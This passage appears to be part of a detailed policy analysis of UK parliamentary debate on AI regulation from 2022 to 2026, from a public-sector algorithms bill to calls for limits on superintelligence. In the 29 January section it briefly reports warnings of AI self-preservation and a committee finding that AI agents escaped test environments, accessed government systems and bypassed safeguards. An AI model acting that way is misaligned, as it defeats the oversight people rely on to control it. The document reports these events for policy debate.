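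Camrose also said that clause 2(1) required a detailed assessment before a public body could buy a system, but that clause only sets the bill's scope, and the impact assessment is due before deployment. Clause 4, however, does require the transparency record before "use or procurement", when a council may know little about the product. Camrose was right about pilots too. The bill exempts only test environments, so a trial on real claimants would need all the paperwork. That may be reasonable, because someone can still lose their benefit through a wrong decision in a pilot.

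Camrose objected most strongly to the bill's breadth. The bill defines a system as "any technology that either assists or replaces" human judgement, which could include much ordinary office software. He suggested using the Conservative white paper's definition of AI instead, which refers to autonomy and adaptiveness. That definition would probably exclude simple scoring formulas, though a fixed formula can misjudge a claimant as easily as a system that learns. He also preferred a general duty to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. Clement-Jones had proposed much the same duty in February, when Camrose was still the minister, but his version also included compulsory impact assessments.

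Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired the design panel for the government's new digital centre, supported legislation but worried about the work involved. She understood that Canada had found its rules "very heavy and difficult" to implement and that officials there had needed a lot of training. Clement-Jones, who had based his bill on the Canadian directive, called it "perfectly practical", but neither gave figures. The work would probably be hardest for small councils, which would need outside reviewers and trained staff for each tool.

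For the Labour government, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch argued that existing measures already did most of what the bill proposed. Government policy now required departments to use the ATRS, and a policy was easier to test and revise than a law. The ATRS's questions about risks and alternatives overlapped with an impact assessment. Data protection law required a separate assessment of high-risk uses of personal data. People also had the right to know about significant decisions made by software alone, to contest them and to have a human review them. In a later letter to Camrose, Jones (2025) described the ATRS mandate as "sufficient to deliver meaningful transparency".

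Jones's argument does not work well for the housing benefit claimant. The government requires departments and their arm's-length bodies to use the ATRS but only recommends it to councils. The extra data protection rights apply to solely automated decisions, and here an officer decides. The claimant would still have the general protection of data and equality law, but neither measure Jones relied on would make the council explain how the score had affected the claim.

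Clement-Jones said the government had a "dangerous confidence" in these measures and risked losing the public's trust. He pointed to the 3.3 million people who had opted out of sharing their NHS data. The Labour peer Lord Knight asked why the bill left out private employers, some of whom use software to hire and fire. Clement-Jones answered that a government with reservations about his limited bill would have even more about a broader one.

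### After the Lords vote

No peer tabled an amendment, so the bill skipped its committee stage, and the Lords passed it on 7 February 2025. Even so, the government still saw no need for the law, and the Conservatives still disliked the drafting, though they had not tried to change it. The bill went to the Commons, but Parliament's records show no second reading there. Private members' bills do not carry over between sessions, so it lapsed when the 2024–26 session ended.

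The government was by then publishing ATRS records faster. On the day the bill passed, Lord Leong said on its behalf that 14 new records had been published in December and another ten in the previous week. With the nine that Clement-Jones had counted earlier, the total was about 33. By October 2023, the Public Law Project already knew of more than 55 automated systems in the public sector. Leong said the mandate covered local authorities, which contradicted Jones's letter. Clement-Jones said the mandate covered neither councils nor police forces.

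The parliamentary group took up the subject on 5 June 2025, when it hosted the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, at a breakfast in the Commons. Edwards launched his office's strategy on AI and biometrics there. He promised a statutory code of practice for organisations deploying AI, and said he would set expectations for automated decisions in recruitment and public services. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) records Clement-Jones welcoming the strategy and calling privacy "a precondition for sustainable AI adoption". His published remarks do not mention his bill. Camrose, the bill's main critic, was on the group's membership list.

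Three of the four witnesses came from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander. Deloitte and Osborne Clarke had helped pay for the group's secretariat. The only witness from a public body was Jonny Hoyle, a social worker at North Yorkshire Council who had found it traumatic to read his own care records. He thought AI might help children in care make sense of their records, or identify adults who could keep a child safe, but he warned that it could wrongly label someone a risk. The breakfast gave the regulator a good audience for his plans, but no witness spoke as the subject of an automated decision.

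The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law two weeks later, on 19 June. Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation had allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects only in limited cases, such as when the person consented or another law authorised them. The Act lets organisations make such decisions much more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. People keep the right to know about the decision, contest it and have a human review it. Clement-Jones had called the plan a "watering down" of people's rights.

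The Act is stricter than the old rule in one respect, because it treats a decision as solely automated unless a human has had a meaningful part in it. In Hansard, Jones defends this as a way to prevent rubber-stamping. A claimant now has a clear right to the safeguards if the benefits officer follows the score without looking into the case, but not if the officer considers the case, even if the score counted most in the decision.

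## From existing regulators to limits on superintelligence, 2022–2026

In July 2022 the Conservative government published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators, much as the Lords AI committee had recommended four years earlier. In *Parliamentary Tech Champion* (2022), Metcalfe called it "promising" that the paper stressed not interfering too much with innovation and aimed to make Britain the best place in the world to start an AI company. His article, from September of that year, lists economic and social benefits and mentions no risks. He sounded warier at the UK Internet Governance Forum that November, so the article probably doesn't give his whole view.

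The government turned the paper into a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. The financial regulator, for instance, would ask whether a bank's lending software was fair and whether a rejected applicant could contest the result. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to add a legal duty later, if it proved necessary, for regulators to have due regard to them.

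Metcalfe was by then back on the Commons science committee, which wanted more than this. In its interim report on the governance of AI, in August 2023, the committee urged ministers to introduce a tightly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament, but they did not. In its final report, in May 2024, it said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary promises fell short. Neither report shows what Metcalfe thought.

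### The white paper meeting, February 2024

On 26 February 2024 the parliamentary group met Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, to discuss the government's response to its white paper consultation. Bhatti had offered to come after seeing Metcalfe, who chaired the meeting. The group labels its record, *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), a "creative transcript", so it may not give the speakers' exact words.

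Bhatti accepted that the most capable AI systems would eventually need binding rules, but said that imposing them now "would risk derailing the progress" Britain was making. Regulators had until the end of April to set out their plans, and would share £10 million to build their expertise. The science committee later called that sum clearly insufficient.

Some of the pressure for mandatory rules came from business. Zoe Webster, AI director at BT, supported mandatory reporting and wanted the government to make the commitments from the Bletchley AI summit of November 2023 compulsory "sooner rather than later". She was shocked at how badly suppliers answered basic questions about the AI they were trying to sell her. Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep up with private companies that could outspend them.

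Clement-Jones asked how standards for testing, risk management and audit could work "unless you mandate them in some shape or form". He did not see how regulators could hold anyone to account without enforcement powers. Bhatti replied that they might disagree, and that the time for binding measures "is not now". When Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked what the eventual rules might look like, Bhatti said only that the government would not "stand idly by" if developers left the voluntary process.

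In 2024 Metcalfe hosted a discussion of the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, and questioned the minister, Bhatti, about one of its gaps, the risk of deception. He thought the public had little idea how fast AI was changing things, and he worried about elections in particular, since people with bad intentions might ignore regulation. He asked whether "some kind of body" should act as "a buffer and filter", checking that information was what it appeared to be. Bhatti talked about social media companies and public education instead. A body that filtered political information would have been more intrusive than anything in the white paper, and Metcalfe did not say who would run it. But he did not challenge the policy itself, which he had backed in 2022.

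### From compulsory standards to red lines

In 2024 Clement-Jones also published *Living with the Algorithm*, a book on AI governance. An author's note on the website of the bookseller Abbey's describes him as a founding member of the OECD's parliamentary group on AI and a former consultant to the Council of Europe's first committee on AI. In keeping with that background, he told Bhatti that he wanted compulsory standards that incorporated the OECD's principles. At that meeting he was still concerned with how organisations test and audit AI, and did not suggest that there was any kind of AI they should not build.

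Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. A year later it had published nothing, and Clement-Jones asked why ministers were not acting more urgently. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, promised a consultation but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". In Hansard's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), from September, he could tell peers only that the consultation would not start that month.

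On 22 September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Clement-Jones joined, and the campaign's website quotes him calling it "a major wake up call for policy makers and AI developers". ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also lists him and Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, as supporters. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, but the statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems and does not mention a ban.

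Clement-Jones then raised the subject three times in one month. In the 8 January debate recorded in Hansard as *AI Systems* (2026), he called for binding legislation "ahead of AGI or superintelligence", and still saw international technical standards as a good basis for it. He asked the minister, Lord Leong, whether regulating AI only where people use it gave "a free pass" to developers. Leong said the government was still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data or models. On 26 January, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*, Clement-Jones asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published a consultation. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, for the government, gave no date for one.

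### The argument of 29 January

Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, and Clement-Jones made his fullest case for limits on development. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he begins by saying that major AI companies are explicitly trying to build superintelligence, which he defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains, and that many experts think they could do so within five to ten years.

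The parliamentary group had just heard the opposite view from Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, who gave evidence on 26 January, the same day as Clement-Jones's question. The law firm CMS summarised the session in *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). LeCun said that AI was still very far from matching human intelligence, and that people overrate it because it handles language well, when language is much simpler than the physical world. He compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about "turbo jets in 1915".

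Events later in 2026 weakened that comparison. By the end of November, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected and might soon improve themselves without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI systems had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

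Clement-Jones then said that no method exists to contain or control systems smarter than people. He cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI systems show "signs of self-preservation", and a large cyber-espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. The campaign is poor evidence for this point because people were directing the AI, and security law can address that kind of misuse. Better examples came later, in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

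LeCun expected future systems to abandon today's agentic designs because those are "too difficult to control". He and Clement-Jones disagreed largely about what companies would build next, and how soon. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd told peers about a £15 million research programme on keeping AI reliable and in line with human values, and about the AI Security Institute's work tracking abilities that could help a system evade human control. She did not say that anyone had solved the problem of control.

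Clement-Jones argued that rules on how people use such a system will fail if nobody can control it, and that nobody can "regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator" sector by sector. A regulator can order a bank to switch off its lending software, but the order works only if the bank can switch it off. Rules on use also have a more ordinary weakness, which he did not mention. A developer can train a powerful model and use it inside its own laboratory long before any bank or hospital buys it, so no sector's regulator has a reason to examine it. That would justify some rules for developers even if superintelligence were decades away.

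Lloyd answered that existing regulators best understood the risks in their sectors. She added that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, thanks to close collaboration with the companies. The government was therefore already examining models at the developer level, but the institute had, as Clement-Jones said, "advisory powers only". Lloyd would not speculate about further legislation.

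He concluded that the state must limit AI development itself. LeCun, by contrast, had told the group to regulate deployment and leave research alone. Otherwise, he said, researchers would stop sharing their work, open-source AI would die and the biggest companies would capture the regulator. The other three witnesses didn't want a general AI bill yet either. Bob de Caux, who runs AI at a software company, preferred rules for each sector; Viv Kendon, a professor of quantum computing, thought it was too early for one; and Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning, wanted regulators to understand the technology first.

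Clement-Jones did not address LeCun's objection in his speech. How serious the objection is depends on which limits Clement-Jones wanted. He listed several of ControlAI's proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, licences for advanced AI and proof of safety before deployment, but did not say which he would put into law. To enforce a ban, officials would have to recognise a superintelligence project before it succeeded. A licence could instead depend on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, and leave most research alone, although it might still favour companies that could afford to comply.

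He also seems to have mixed up two campaigns. He told peers that the red lines call was for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. The call is for governments to agree on where the red lines should be. His words closely match a separate statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

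### The Montreal comparison

Limits in Britain would achieve little if developers elsewhere carried on, so Clement-Jones also had to show that a fast global agreement was possible. His example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said that, even during the Cold War, "every country signed it within two years".

This is wrong, because the protocol had only 46 signatories. It took effect quickly, in January 1989, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, and it did not cover every country until 2009. He was right about the Cold War, since both the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987.

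The actual history may support his case better than his account of it does. The countries that made most of the chemicals acted first. They restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and, in 1990, agreed on a fund to help poorer countries with the costs, after which China and India joined. A treaty on superintelligence could likewise begin with the few countries able to build it. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit what some AI companies are trying to build. Checking what happens inside a data centre is also likely to be harder than counting tonnes of chemicals. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), said Britain would explore how its expertise in computer hardware could help to verify developers' claims.

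### Competing proposals for a law

By the summer of 2026 there were several ideas of what an AI law should do. On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, opened a short Lords debate by arguing for a bill covering every sector. He was concerned about harms such as software rejecting job applicants who do not know it exists. According to Westminster Brief, Clement-Jones supported him, citing a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Clement-Jones accused the government of abandoning a manifesto commitment and asked why it would not bring in a "cross-sector framework".

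Labour's manifesto had not promised one. It promised only rules for companies developing the most powerful models, which would do nothing for Holmes's job applicants, most of whom are probably assessed by much simpler software. Clement-Jones has good reasons to want both laws.

Other peers wanted different approaches. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, proposed a short law giving existing regulators a duty to apply a set of principles, much like the duty envisaged in the white paper, and opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make the AI Security Institute an independent body in law, so that a later government could not shut it down quickly. Baroness Harding asked for a commission like Warnock's before any legislation. The minister again defended regulating AI at the point of use. When Holmes asked what would happen in a field that had no competent regulator, she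 did not answer the question, saying instead that consistency was not always the first priority.

In January Clement-Jones told the Lords that he was still optimistic about AI's potential, and that its adoption would stall without public confidence in human control. That spring he and the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins published a party paper, which Collins described in the Commons as "pro-innovation" and "pro-trust" (Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026)). The sign-up page for the paper, Collins and Clement-Jones's *A Liberal Vision for AI*, mentions talks with more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Anthropic, Google and the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity. According to the page, the paper calls for a skills strategy, better infrastructure and less dependence on foreign technology.

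On 23 June Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which it had signed nearly two years earlier, and whether the time had come to champion binding obligations. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lloyd gives no date. She replies that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and leaves countries free to apply it through sector regulators. Ratifying it on those terms would change little in Britain, at least for developers.

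The most authoritative support for a general law came on 14 September, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, made up of MPs and peers, called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and impose strong sanctions. It also thought large developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. It based its case on harms already happening rather than on superintelligence, citing sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. Its argument is closer to Clement-Jones's public-sector bill than to his speech of 29 January.

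The Labour MP Alex Sobel's narrower Artificial Superintelligence Bill had reached the Commons six days earlier. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and seek a treaty, but that the government opposed it.

### The government's position in December 2026

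Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Burnham had reorganised AI policy when he took office in July, abolishing the science department and promoting Narayan. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In his written statement, he said ministers were considering whether the cyber security bill then in the Lords could better protect essential services against loss of control over AI.

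The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought this left large gaps. In November it pointed out that the state had no legal right to examine models and that there were no controls on how developers trained them or used them internally. It also discussed mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous work.

Twelve days later Burnham said that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". He set out four guardrails, including the ability to step in when AI goes wrong and checks on developers' work by independent experts, and said Britain would seek agreement on them as a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. Ministers had moved much closer to Clement-Jones's view of the danger since January, when Lloyd was mostly describing the work of existing regulators, but they still did not accept his remedy. They planned to seek international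 agreement before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law. He rejected a legal duty to have them independently tested before release and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's worry is reasonable because Britain is a small market, though companies would lose customers by leaving. According to Constantin, officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. But if that access depends only on the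 companies' agreement, the companies can withdraw it, which is the weakness Clement-Jones had complained about in January.
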